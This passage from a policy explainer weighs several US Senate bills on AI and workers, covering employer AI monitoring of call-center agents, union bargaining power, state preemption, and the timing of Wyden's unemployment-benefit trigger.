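The retailer could comply with all six bills and still use AI to monitor its agents' calls, score their performance and choose whom to fire, without consulting any of them. The Workforce of the Future Act would only produce recommendations on involving workers. Warner's fund would go slightly further by requiring employers to set up procedures for consulting affected workers, but only if they wanted its grants.

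With more bargaining power, the agents might win a promise of retraining before any layoffs, or a share of the savings from the AI system. Either could be worth more to them than a retraining course after they had lost their jobs. But few private-sector workers belong to a union, so most couldn't bargain collectively unless Congress also made unions easier to form. Rules against particular uses of AI, such as firing someone over a score she can't challenge, would cover all workers, whether or not they belong to a union.

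The signers also want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This conflicts with the draft Great American AI Act, which would block some state AI laws.

Unions have been more supportive of Sen. Mark Kelly's bill, which would create an AI Horizon Fund paid for by the industry. In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by Kelly's office, the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praise the bill for giving workers a say.

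### Whether large programs are premature

Measured job losses from AI are still small, and senators and witnesses at the July hearing broadly expected it to affect tasks and skills most immediately, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*. On this view, Congress should improve the data first and spend heavily only if the data show a need.

That is a good argument against training hundreds of thousands of people for jobs chosen by guesswork. It also applies to some extent to parts of Wyden's bill, because higher weekly benefits and the jobseeker's allowance would cost money even if AI displaced nobody. More generous benefits also tend to keep people out of work somewhat longer. Wyden can answer that low benefits and patchy coverage are already problems, regardless of AI.

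The argument is much weaker against the trigger, which wouldn't fund extra weeks of benefits until unemployment rose. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published by Equitable Growth, calls uncertainty about AI "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. Delay is also risky because states need time to change their laws and computer systems. When claims surged during the pandemic in 2020, many people waited weeks for their first payment. Wyden's bill would give states until January 2028 to meet most of its new standards for regular benefits, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, some people might not get a larger payment for a year.
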